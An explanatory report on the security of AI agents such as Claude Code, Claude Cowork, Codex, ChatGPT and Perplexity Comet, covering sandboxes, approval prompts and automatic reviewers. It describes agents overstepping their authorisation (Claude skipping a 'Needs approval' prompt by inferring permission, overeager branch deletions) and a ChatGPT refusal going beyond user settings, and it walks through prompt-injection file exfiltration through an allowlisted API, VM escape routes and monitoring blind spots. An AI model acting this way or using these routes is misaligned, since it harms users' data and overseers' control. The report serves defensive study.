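The type of sandbox predicted some results well. Daytona leaked the most because its containers expose much of the host's system information to the code. But arrakis, which uses virtual machines, did worst on reachable features, partly because its default setup gave the code access to an interface for creating more virtual machines. It had also missed 12 releases of its isolation software, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona had the weakest isolation by design but received fixes promptly.

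None of the five products combined a virtual machine with continuous, public fuzzing of the software that runs it. Only gVisor had such fuzzing. The software behind microsandbox had no published flaws, but the researchers do not count that in its favour because they found no sign that anyone had fuzzed it. They also do not rank the products overall, since operators face different threats.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed that one organisation runs untrusted code on machines it controls. They left out attacks between customers who share a service, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and attacks that infer secrets from details such as timing. None of the six measurements covers which websites the code can contact, so a product could do well on all of them and still let an agent send out every file it can read. For someone running Claude Code or Codex on a laptop, that is usually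 a more immediate danger than a kernel flaw, because the agent can misuse the access it already has without exploiting a flaw.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A project folder may come from a stranger, and its settings can make a coding agent run commands. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's code run before the user had told Claude Code whether to trust the folder.

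In the simplest case, a programmer downloads a project to review a proposed change. The project's settings file contains a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before it asked whether the programmer trusted the project, so the hook ran. The model played no part in this, so better training could not have prevented it. The sandbox wouldn't have helped either, because hooks run outside it with the user's full access.

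The engineers had assumed that a file already on the user's computer was safe to process. They fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it processes or runs anything from the project's settings. They now advise other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

Until version 2.1.285, in autumn 2026, Claude Code let a project's settings restore the option to run commands outside the sandbox after the user had switched it off in their personal settings. Claude Code now gives the user's refusal priority. It also ignores project settings that would switch off the file restrictions or start the session in auto mode. Other project settings can still loosen the sandbox unless an administrator or the user has locked it, so the decision to trust a folder remains important.

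Codex takes a similar precaution, and may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. Both products also let confined commands write to most of the project but prevent them from changing certain files. Codex protects its own settings and the folder where Git, the standard version-control program, keeps its records. If an agent could edit these files, it could loosen its own sandbox for the next session or leave a script for Git to run later without confinement. Claude Code's list is longer and includes the settings of popular code editors and the files that a terminal runs when it opens. Users can't exempt a file from this list without turning off the file restrictions altogether.

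Such lists cover only the files their authors thought of. Researchers reported in July 2026 that programs the user trusts may later run files an agent wrote inside its sandbox.

### An instruction the user pasted

None of these precautions helps much if the user passes on a hostile instruction. In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, Claude sent out a file of credentials in almost every run. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

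When staff later discussed the prompt on the company's internal Slack, someone noticed that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack and might follow it. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they could tell if an agent picked it up.

Claude Code's approval prompts offer little protection when an attacker has already fooled the user, because that same user decides whether to approve the action. Limits on files and network destinations apply no matter who gave the instruction, and each limit depends on the other. Anthropic warns that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, while an agent that can change any file could alter the system to regain network access.

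Turning on Claude Code's sandbox would not by itself provide both limits. Confined commands can read credential files by default, because the sandbox has no built-in list of files to protect. The network limit would stop the first attempt to contact the attacker's address, but the user or the classifier could then approve it. To prevent that approval, the user has to keep commands from leaving the sandbox and set a closed list of websites, so that the proxy refuses all others without prompting. Codex turns network access off by default, which is safer, but its requests for access beyond the sandbox's limits would still go to the deceived user unless approvals were off.

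A complete ban on reading credentials would stop many legitimate tasks, such as uploading code to a company's private server. Claude Code offers an alternative called masking. The confined command sees a placeholder instead of the real password or key, and the proxy substitutes the real one only in requests to websites the user has chosen. If Claude sent the placeholder to an attacker, it would not let them log in. Claude could still misuse the credential on an approved website, so Soldani calls masking a grant of use.

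Masking also needs careful configuration. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so tools that need it fail inside the sandbox. On Linux, the user can specify a pattern to mask only the secret part of a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets the command read the real file.

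## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine around the agent's code

Claude Code leaves its users to judge unfamiliar commands and choose sandbox settings. Anthropic wanted to ask less of the people using Claude Cowork, which applies the same agent to office work such as sorting files and drafting reports. The first Mac version of Cowork, released on 12 January 2026, ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor separates the simulated computer (the guest) from the real one (the host).

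### Why office workers got a stronger boundary

In a March 2026 comment on the forum Hacker News, Felix Rieseberg, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, gave three reasons for the design. Claude solves many office problems by writing small programs, so it needs a computer it can set up freely, which shouldn't be the user's own. A virtual machine also let Anthropic make firmer guarantees about what Claude can do than other sandboxes would. And Cowork would not have to ask for approval of commands that most users can't assess.

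Experience with Claude Code supports the last reason. Anthropic found that Claude Code users, who are typically programmers, approved about 93% of permission prompts. Someone who can't read a command has even less basis for refusing it.

At launch, Anthropic still advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), Willison called this advice unfair to people who don't program. The virtual machine did not solve that problem, because an injected instruction could still make the agent misuse any files the user had connected.

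### What outsiders found in the app

When Willison connected a folder of drafts to Cowork, Claude ran a command on it using a path that began with "/sessions", which was not the folder's location on his Mac. From this he guessed that Cowork had attached the folder to a container. He then had Claude Code search the app's files. It found that the app used Apple's Virtualization framework and downloaded a Linux disk image, so the environment was a full virtual machine.

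Willison also asked Cowork to describe its own environment and posted the answer, under his username simonw, as *Linux Container Environment Report* (2026). The virtual machine ran Ubuntu 22.04 with four processor cores and just under 4 GB of memory. Claude copied the individual readings correctly but guessed how the parts fitted together. Its diagram placed Bubblewrap, the Linux sandbox program, around the virtual machine, a mistake that a reader pointed out. Bubblewrap doesn't run on a Mac, and the report's process list shows it running inside the virtual machine.

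Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, from March 2026, relies much less on the agent's own account. The firm's researchers read the app's code and logs and opened the guest's disk image. They confirmed the operating system and the hardware, but made at least one doubtful inference. They concluded that gVisor had blocked a program's attempt to open a network connection, but Willison's report shows an ordinary Ubuntu kernel and a seccomp filter, so seccomp is the more likely cause.

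The researchers also found 174 settings that Anthropic could change from its servers. During their study, one of these settings turned on Claude's ability to control the desktop, with no update to the app. An analyst who records only the app's version number could miss a change in what the agent can do.

In May, Anthropic confirmed the outsiders' main finding, that Cowork ran in a virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization framework on the Mac and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. Outsiders had not established which protections would hold if the agent took control of the virtual machine, but Anthropic explained which ones it expected to hold.

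### Folders, credentials and the network

Anthropic says it deliberately kept the guest's own controls minimal. Pluto found that the guest had no firewall rules and that coworkd, the service that manages Claude's sessions, ran with full administrative rights. Each session did get its own ordinary user account and a freshly formatted disk. Pluto concluded that the real boundary was the virtual machine itself.

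When a user connects a folder, it appears inside the guest, where Claude can access it. Anthropic offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third is useful because the virtual machine doesn't protect files in a connected folder from Claude, and Pluto found that Anthropic had turned off warnings about destructive commands in the guest. Companies can also restrict which folders employees may connect, as Anthropic's *Local access* explains for third-party deployments of the app.

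Connected folders remain after a session ends, so if an injected instruction makes Claude save hostile text in one, a later session may load it. Claude's settings folder, which Cowork also attaches to the virtual machine, carries the same risk. Anthropic expects this kind of attack to become more important as agents keep more information between sessions.

Passwords and other long-term credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store. The guest receives only a single-session token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. An injected instruction can't make Claude reveal a password that never entered the guest, but it could make Claude misuse the token while the session lasts.

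The guest's network traffic goes to a proxy on the host, which compares each destination with an allowlist. When Pluto's researchers asked Claude to fetch a page from an unlisted site, the error message named the proxy as the cause.

Two of Claude's features operate outside the virtual machine, as Anthropic tells users, so these limits do not cover them. An optional extension lets Claude work in the user's own Chrome browser, where the user may already be logged in to many sites. The other feature lets it control the mouse and keyboard of the real desktop.

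### Files that left through an approved address

PromptArmor, a security firm, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after the launch. In its demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and gives Cowork a file from the internet that contains hidden instructions. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a loan document to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval. The researchers used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but Opus 4.5 also leaked data in a second test.

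The allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork reaches the model through it. That address also accepts file uploads, which go to the account whose key is sent with the request. The proxy checked where the request was going but not which account would receive the file, so the data got out even though every part of the sandbox worked as designed.

Rehberger had already reported the flaw in claude.ai, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the flaw. Cowork, which can access folders on users' own computers, then inherited it. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic said it would update the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

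Anthropic repaired the flaw with a second proxy. It decrypts traffic to Anthropic's interface and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with anyone else's key fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address for the agent. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. The repair probably came within a month, because by 12 February a reader of Willison's report had found log entries on Windows about such a proxy approving a token.

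Pluto's researchers worked out which traffic the new check covered by looking at certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. A proxy that decrypts traffic has to replace the website's certificate with its own. Inside the guest, they found a substitute certificate for Anthropic's interface but genuine ones for GitHub and the main software libraries. The proxy therefore could not check which account would receive data sent to those sites.

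Anthropic now describes an allowlist as granting capabilities, since approving a domain gives the agent every function that domain offers. On that view, a reviewer has to check whether an outsider could receive data through each approved domain, for example through an account, a public comment or a forwarding service. GitHub is therefore much riskier to approve than a site that only serves downloads. Copilot's allowlist of image sources had failed for the same reason.

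Anthropic could extend the account check to other sites, but it would have to decrypt their traffic too and write a separate rule for each site's accounts. Decrypting the traffic would break programs that accept only certificates from a built-in list of issuers. A company that doesn't need GitHub in Cowork can more easily leave it off the list of allowed sites.

### If the agent takes over the guest

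Claude normally runs in the guest as an ordinary user. A flaw in the guest's kernel could give Claude administrative control (root access), which would let it switch off any protection that the guest itself enforces. According to Anthropic, two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work because they operate outside the guest's kernel.

The location of each check therefore matters, and outsiders sometimes get it wrong. Pluto reported that the decrypting proxy runs on the host, while Anthropic says it runs in the guest. Pluto's own evidence supports Anthropic's account, because the substitute certificate carried the name of coworkd, which runs in the guest.

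The table shows what would probably happen to each protection on a Mac. Only the result for folders comes from a published test.

| Protection | Where it operates | If Claude gains root access in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host's kernel and programs | Hypervisor | Holds unless the hypervisor has a flaw |
| List of approved websites | Proxy on the host, according to Pluto | Should hold |
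| Keychain credentials kept out of the guest | Host | Should hold |
| Session accounts and system-call filter | Guest | Fails |
| Check on Anthropic accounts | Proxy in the guest | Probably fails |
| Limit to connected folders | Guest | Failed in July 2026 |

The last row contradicts the impression Anthropic gave in May, when it wrote that nothing on the host was visible beyond the connected folder and the settings folder. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that the security firm Accomplish AI found the Mac's entire disk attached to the guest, hidden only from ordinary users. With root access, Claude could read and change any file that the logged-in Mac user could, including access keys stored in ordinary files. The host had shared far more than it needed to and relied on the guest to hide the excess, but the hypervisor itself had not failed.

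Anthropic closed the report without a fix. Sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine would have protected the rest of the disk even from an attacker with root access, whereas fixing one kernel flaw protects it only until someone finds another. The security firm SOCRadar notes that the attack depends on several conditions, including a vulnerable guest kernel, and knows of no confirmed use by real attackers.

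### Moving the agent loop out

In the first version, the harness also ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork could not tell the user what was wrong. Duke University's *What Claude Cowork Actually Does and What It Doesn't* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the app briefly lost its connection and could not reconnect until the user cleared all its stored data.

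Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept only commands and Claude's own programs in the virtual machine. The tools that read and write files in connected folders, the tool that fetches web pages, and local connectors had also moved to the host, according to Anthropic's June 2026 *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. A local connector is a program on the user's computer that links Claude to another application, such as a database. Some connectors had never worked in the virtual machine because they needed other programs on the host.

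Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still restricts the files and websites that Claude's code can reach. The argument is sound for that code, because an injected instruction still can't make a program inside the virtual machine access the host, even though the loop that requested the program now runs outside.

The argument is weaker for the tools that moved, because the file tools now depend on the desktop app to reject any path outside the connected folders. This is still a hard boundary, but a single mistake in the app's check could expose the user's other files. Anthropic warns that custom components are usually the weakest part of a system. The new design also puts a controlling program outside the sandbox again, which the first version had avoided. This loses less protection than it seems to, because the guest already had the Mac's whole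 disk attached.

Local connectors changed the most. They run with the user's access, like any installed program, and some can send messages or control other applications. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

An outside analyst could test Anthropic's claim with harmless requests. The most important test is to ask Cowork to run a command when the virtual machine isn't available. Anthropic says commands then fail with the message "workspace unavailable" while the file and web tools keep working. If the command ran anyway, the loop would be running it on the host, as Claude Code does by default when its sandbox is missing.

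The analyst could then put an invented code word in a file outside the connected folder and ask for it twice, once through a command and once through the file tool. Both requests should fail, even if a link inside the folder points to the file. To block access through the link, the app must follow it before checking the path. To test network access, the analyst could have a command and the web tool each try to contact an unapproved test server.

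These tests cover only the routes the analyst thinks of. Reading the app's code could reveal others, such as a request that makes the loop run a command outside the virtual machine. Pluto found a setting in the code that would skip permission checks, judging by its name. It was off, but an analyst would want to know what can turn it on. The analyst also has to check which design is running, because some organisations still had the older one in June 2026.

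### What company monitoring cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs and files on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process. The software can't inspect the programs Claude runs inside it, because the isolation that keeps those programs away from the host also blocks the host's security software. After companies' security teams asked about this, Anthropic acknowledged in May that it had missed the risk.

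Administrators can export Cowork's event logs, but Anthropic concedes that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. Pluto found much fuller records on the user's own computer, including transcripts of every tool call. These would help an investigator, but they mainly record what Claude asked for and what came back. If Claude ran a downloaded program, the program's other actions might not appear. The transcripts are also a privacy risk, because any program on the computer could read them and some remained after the user deleted the session.

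An attacker could also exploit the blind spot. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a flaw in the Windows version. The service that manages the virtual machine trusted requests from Anthropic's app too readily, so someone already running code on the computer could take control of the virtual machine and turn off its network restrictions. Anthropic did not accept this as a vulnerability, because the attacker must already have code running on the computer. That is a fair reply about the user's files, since such an attacker could probably read many of them anyway. But it doesn't address the security firm Armadin's wider concern that the virtual machine gives an attacker somewhere to work that a company's monitoring can't easily see.

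Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets companies retrieve records of their employees' use of Claude, did not cover Cowork in June 2026 but did by September. The separate audit log still did not cover Cowork, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026).

### The move to Anthropic's servers

Since July 2026, Cowork has run new sessions on Anthropic's servers by default. In a post that Willison reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026), Rieseberg said Anthropic made the change because users disliked how much disk space and battery power the virtual machine used, and because their work stopped when they closed their laptops. He did not mention the flaw that Accomplish AI had found, though the change removes it for cloud sessions.

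Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the current design. The table compares it with the two earlier ones.

| Part | First version | After the loop moved | Cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Guest on the user's computer | User's computer, outside the guest | Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and Claude's programs | Guest | Guest | Sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
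| Access to the user's files | Folder attached to the guest | Desktop app checks the path; folder also attached to the guest | Desktop app checks each request |
| Local connectors | Guest, where they could work | User's computer | User's computer, if allowed |

A cloud sandbox has no copy of the user's disk. When Claude needs a local file, it sends a request to the desktop app, which checks that the file is in a connected folder. If the app is offline, Claude can't reach the user's computer. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so Claude couldn't change the list of approved sites even with root access inside the sandbox. Network access is off by default for enterprise customers. The only credentials in the sandbox are tokens that expire within hours, and the long-term credentials for online connectors never enter it.

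In exchange, more of the user's data leaves the computer. Even in the first version, anything Claude read went to Anthropic's servers, because the model has always run there. But a program in the local virtual machine could process a large file and return only a total. Now Anthropic's servers receive the file itself. Endpoint detection software also can't monitor these sessions.

Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* warns that isolation doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access a user has granted. If a user connects a mailbox that can send messages, an attacker could inject an instruction to email private data, and the cloud sandbox around Claude's code would not block the message.

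Outsiders will find the new design harder to examine. They can still unpack the desktop app and run harmless commands in the sandbox, but they can no longer open its disk image or read its logs on their own machines. Pluto used the disk image and logs to find where the local version enforced its limits.

The local virtual machine is still in use. On personal Pro and Max plans, it now runs only tasks that users started on their computers before 6 October 2026, but companies with existing desktop installations can keep using it. As of August, it was the only place where Claude could run commands for Chat and Cowork in the government edition, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*. In July, Accomplish AI warned that people who chose local sessions on a Mac were still exposed to the flaw it had reported.

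## Approval prompts in Claude, ChatGPT and Codex

A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing a mailbox the user has connected, so vendors often have the agent ask the user to approve actions that involve it.

An approval prompt is a hard boundary only if ordinary software always blocks the action until the user answers. If a model decides which actions need a prompt, the boundary is soft, even if the software always waits for an answer once a prompt appears. Even a prompt that always appears protects users only if they read it. Anyone using the product can see whether prompts appear. Finding out what triggers them is harder, and measuring how carefully people read them requires data that vendors mostly keep private.

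### Testing the permission settings

Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington tested five agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser.

The researchers used the walkthrough method, which means studying an app by working through it as a user would. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account, noted which permission settings the menus offered, and granted a few permissions. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They then requested tasks that the settings should have allowed, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under each setting in a fresh session. Finally,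 they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent failed and whether the menus showed the change.

This method shows what a user can control but reveals little about the software behind the settings. Michael and Roesner repeated the tests that gave surprising results but do not estimate how often each behaviour occurs. They also caution that the products change quickly and may behave differently between runs.

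### The prompt that Claude skipped

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action in a connected service: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. No setting guaranteed that Claude would ask every time, so users who wanted that could only block the action.

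Claude's web page logged its tool calls in the browser's console, which anyone can open. The entry for this call had a field named "approvalRequired" set to "false". When the researchers asked Claude why it had not sought approval, it said it had inferred permission from their request.

The console entry is stronger evidence than Claude's explanation, because the product's software wrote the entry as part of making the call, and models' accounts of themselves are often unreliable. The entry also shows that the product had marked the call as not needing approval, which rules out the possibility that the software requested a prompt and the page failed to show it.

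The entry does not show what set the value to "false". Michael and Roesner attribute it to a language model that reviews actions in place of the user. That is plausible, since Anthropic uses such a reviewer in Claude Code, but a fixed rule that treats all drafts as harmless would produce the same entry. A tester could explore this by explicitly asking for a draft in some runs and, in others, setting a task for which a draft would be useful but is not requested. If the value changed with the wording, something was probably interpreting the request.

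It is also unclear whether Anthropic's servers would have rejected an unapproved call if the value had been "true". Creating a draft is much less serious than sending one, so the result does not show that Claude would send email without asking.

### Prompts and permissions in the other agents

In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user complains of the same behaviour when ChatGPT updates a planning database. ChatGPT also refused to send an email that the researchers had worded like a prompt injection, citing OpenAI's safety checks. An AI safeguard seems to have imposed a restriction beyond the user's settings.

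Agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. ChatGPT used Gmail there without asking, although it needed permission to use Gmail in chat mode. OpenAI says that the agent pauses when a site requires a login so that the user can take over the browser. But logging in gives the agent access to the whole site, while an approval prompt covers a single action.

Codex had an explicit setting for automatic review. It was off by default, and users could turn it off again at any time, but it applied to every tool in the session.

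In Cowork, the researchers could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened, although a warning in the app had suggested otherwise. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent fixes were the operating system's own controls, where available, or uninstalling the app. Because the desktop app checks each file request, the limit on folder access may well be a hard boundary, but users could only widen it.

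### What the vendors have changed

| Product | May to June 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, connected services | "Needs approval" sometimes skipped the prompt | "Needs approval" always prompts in Manual mode; in Auto mode, an automated check decides |
| ChatGPT, connected apps | Prompted every time | Several settings, including automatic approval of low-risk actions |
| Claude Cowork, folders | No way to revoke access within the app | Users can delete the task; Anthropic's main guides describe no way to disconnect a folder |

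Anthropic now documents behaviour much like what the walkthrough found. Its *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that in Auto mode, tools marked "Needs approval" run without a prompt unless an automated check flags the action as risky. In late October, Anthropic began making this mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can switch to Manual, which is an improvement on June, but most people would misunderstand the "Needs approval" label under the new default.

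Anthropic is also gradually introducing a setting called "Always ask". It writes that Claude "is built to ask" before each use of the chosen tool. This could mean either that software holds the call until the user approves it or that the model is trained to pause. The setting covers only that tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another one without asking. Cowork has a separate prompt before permanent deletion, but Anthropic warns in *Use Claude Cowork safely* that it does not apply when Claude operates the user's desktop directly.

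ChatGPT's default has moved in the same direction as Claude's. OpenAI now lets users choose whether ChatGPT asks for approval before every action, only before making changes, or only before actions that are not low-risk. The last option is the default unless another setting overrides it. It is a hard boundary if a fixed list determines which actions are low-risk, and a soft one if a model judges each case.

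In Cowork, deleting an old task should end its access to the folder, though the walkthrough reports no test of this. Closing the desktop app suspends cloud tasks' access to connected folders but does not revoke it.

### Do users review what they approve?

Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. By August 2026, the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

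A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's automatic reviewer, which can't become fatigued, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic's comparison with plan approvals is a little more informative. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented, so they don't accept everything. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

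The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

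The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode's would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving, so developers protecting their own code might do better. But many real users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

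### What automatic review catches

Anthropic says that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), and Claude tried to delete the shared copies on a server. The 83% isn't comparable to the 93%, because it is a share of dangerous actions, while the 93% is a share of all prompts, most of them harmless. The closest human equivalent is the testers' 13.6%, though they faced different commands.

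Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. The engineers collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

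Auto mode's 17% miss rate partly reflects how much interruption Anthropic was willing to accept. Auto mode first makes a quick check, then reasons more carefully about anything that check flags. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Claude described the same kind of judgement in the walkthrough when it said it had inferred permission from the request.

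Auto mode did far worse in an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, whose 128 tasks deliberately leave the target, scale or risk of an action vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 115 of the 142 risky actions went ahead, a miss rate of 81%. This is partly because auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without review, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the risky actions it did review. The miss rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the tasks were unusually ambiguous and an AI model did much of the labelling of actions as risky. Still, the result suggests that auto mode depends heavily on how precisely users state what they want.

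Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The difference was larger in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

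### The dispute over automatic review

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend automatic review by comparing it with what people do when prompts annoy them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program outside the sandbox. Other users turn off the restrictions completely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval to leave the sandbox. The automatic reviewer allowed 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user only three times.

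Michael and Roesner object mainly to the loss of control. They say vendors make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that they can barely see or adjust, and that asking by default can create a false appearance of control. They argue that any permission system must be open about when a language model makes the decision. Anthropic's experiment doesn't answer this objection, because a reviewer can be more accurate than a tired user and still override that user's explicit choice to be asked. But the objection doesn't justify constant prompts, and Michael and Roesner cite research on how people start to ignore them. The objection applies more strongly to Claude's chatbot in June than to Claude Code or Codex, where users could see that automatic review was on and turn it off.

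The two reviewers work from different information. Claude Code's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not Claude's comments or the tool results. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude can't argue it into approving an action. But the classifier may be unable to tell whether Claude found a file's name in a search result or made it up. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer usually gets tool results, which give it more context but also expose it to injected text.

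Both reviewers are soft boundaries, so it matters what still limits the agent after a wrong approval. OpenAI's testers misled its reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. Codex consults the reviewer only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, so a wrong approval lets out one action while the sandbox still confines the rest. Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

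### Enforcement schemes from research

Researchers have proposed permission systems that rely less on constant prompts or a model's judgement of each action. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 of these systems, published between 2024 and 2026. Twelve enforce their rules deterministically, through ordinary code or by asking the user. In IsolateGPT and GAAP, for example, the user's answer to a prompt becomes a rule that software applies to later requests. A "Needs approval" rule enforced this way would hold the email draft regardless of how the model interpreted the request.

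Someone still has to write the rules. Twelve of the systems reduce that work, mostly by letting users describe what they want in plain language or by having a model predict suitable rules from the task. Five of these enforce the resulting rules with ordinary code. The model can still write a bad rule, but once the rule exists, an injected instruction can't stop the code from applying it.

Eleven of the 21 systems define their rules with mathematical precision, which makes the rules easier to check for consistency. MiniScope, for instance, calculates the smallest set of permissions that a task needs. None of the 21 combines precise rules, reliable enforcement and little effort for the user, and none has a mathematical proof that its enforcement code works. Most are research prototypes, so they have not faced the pressure from impatient users that led Anthropic and OpenAI to automate approvals.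 Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, which most of the commercial agents already allowed.

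## Perplexity Comet: an agent split between server and browser

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent. The agent can read, click and type on any site where the user is logged in. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that once a user started a task, Comet carried it out without further approval, whereas ChatGPT's agent paused before sensitive operations. Comet's safety therefore depended more on limits that don't rely on the user to step in. Its model runs on Perplexity's servers, which outsiders can't inspect, but the code that carries out the model's commands is on the user's computer.

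### What Zenity unpacked

For Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, an analysis from February 2026, researchers read that code and recorded the messages between the browser and Perplexity's servers. They found four parts:

- Perplexity's servers run the model, which plans the task and issues commands.
- The Sidecar, a panel beside the web page, displays the conversation and passes tasks on. It is itself a web page, loaded from Perplexity's site.
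- Three browser extensions, which are add-on programs, do the work. One, comet-agent, operates web pages. Another manages tabs and gives Perplexity's web app access to the browsing history and the content of open tabs. The third only supplies files for the interface and has no permissions.
- The browser is built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome.

The extensions are not in Google's public store. Perplexity updates them from its own servers, so the code on a user's computer may soon differ from the code that Zenity unpacked.

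### One request through Comet

Suppose a user asks Comet to open a news site and click the top link. The browser sends the request to Perplexity's servers and keeps the connection open, so the model's words appear in the Sidecar as it produces them. When the model needs to operate a page, the servers send a task over this connection to the Sidecar, which passes it to the comet-agent extension. The extension then opens a second connection directly to the servers, where it receives commands and sends back results and screenshots. When the task is finished, the model uses the results to complete its answer on the first connection.

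| Route | What the servers can request |
|---|---|
| First connection, through the Sidecar | Open, close or group tabs; fetch a page's content; start a longer task |
| Second connection, straight to comet-agent | Click, drag, scroll and press keys; fill in forms; go to an address; read the page; open tabs; start a helper agent |

Comet-agent sends the model a web page's accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers produce for screen readers, because the page's full code is too long and cluttered. Each link, button and text box in the tree has a reference number, so the model can specify a click on element 32, for example. The model can also click a point on the screen or get the page as plain text.

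The reference numbers help the model find a button, but they don't show who wrote the words around it. In one attack, Zenity's researchers put text that looked like a numbered button in a calendar invitation, and the agent treated it as a real control.

### Where code could refuse an action

| Point on the path | What software could refuse there | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, before the model processes a page | Pages with hidden instructions | An AI classifier screens pages, which is a soft boundary |
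| Servers, before a command goes out | Commands that don't fit the task | Unpacking the client can't show this |
| Sidecar | Tasks for the extension | It passes tasks on; Zenity describes no refusals |
| comet-agent | Commands involving forbidden addresses | It refuses several kinds |
| Chromium | Actions that only a person should take | The agent's clicks look like the user's |
| Website | Requests from an agent | It usually sees only the user's logged-in session |

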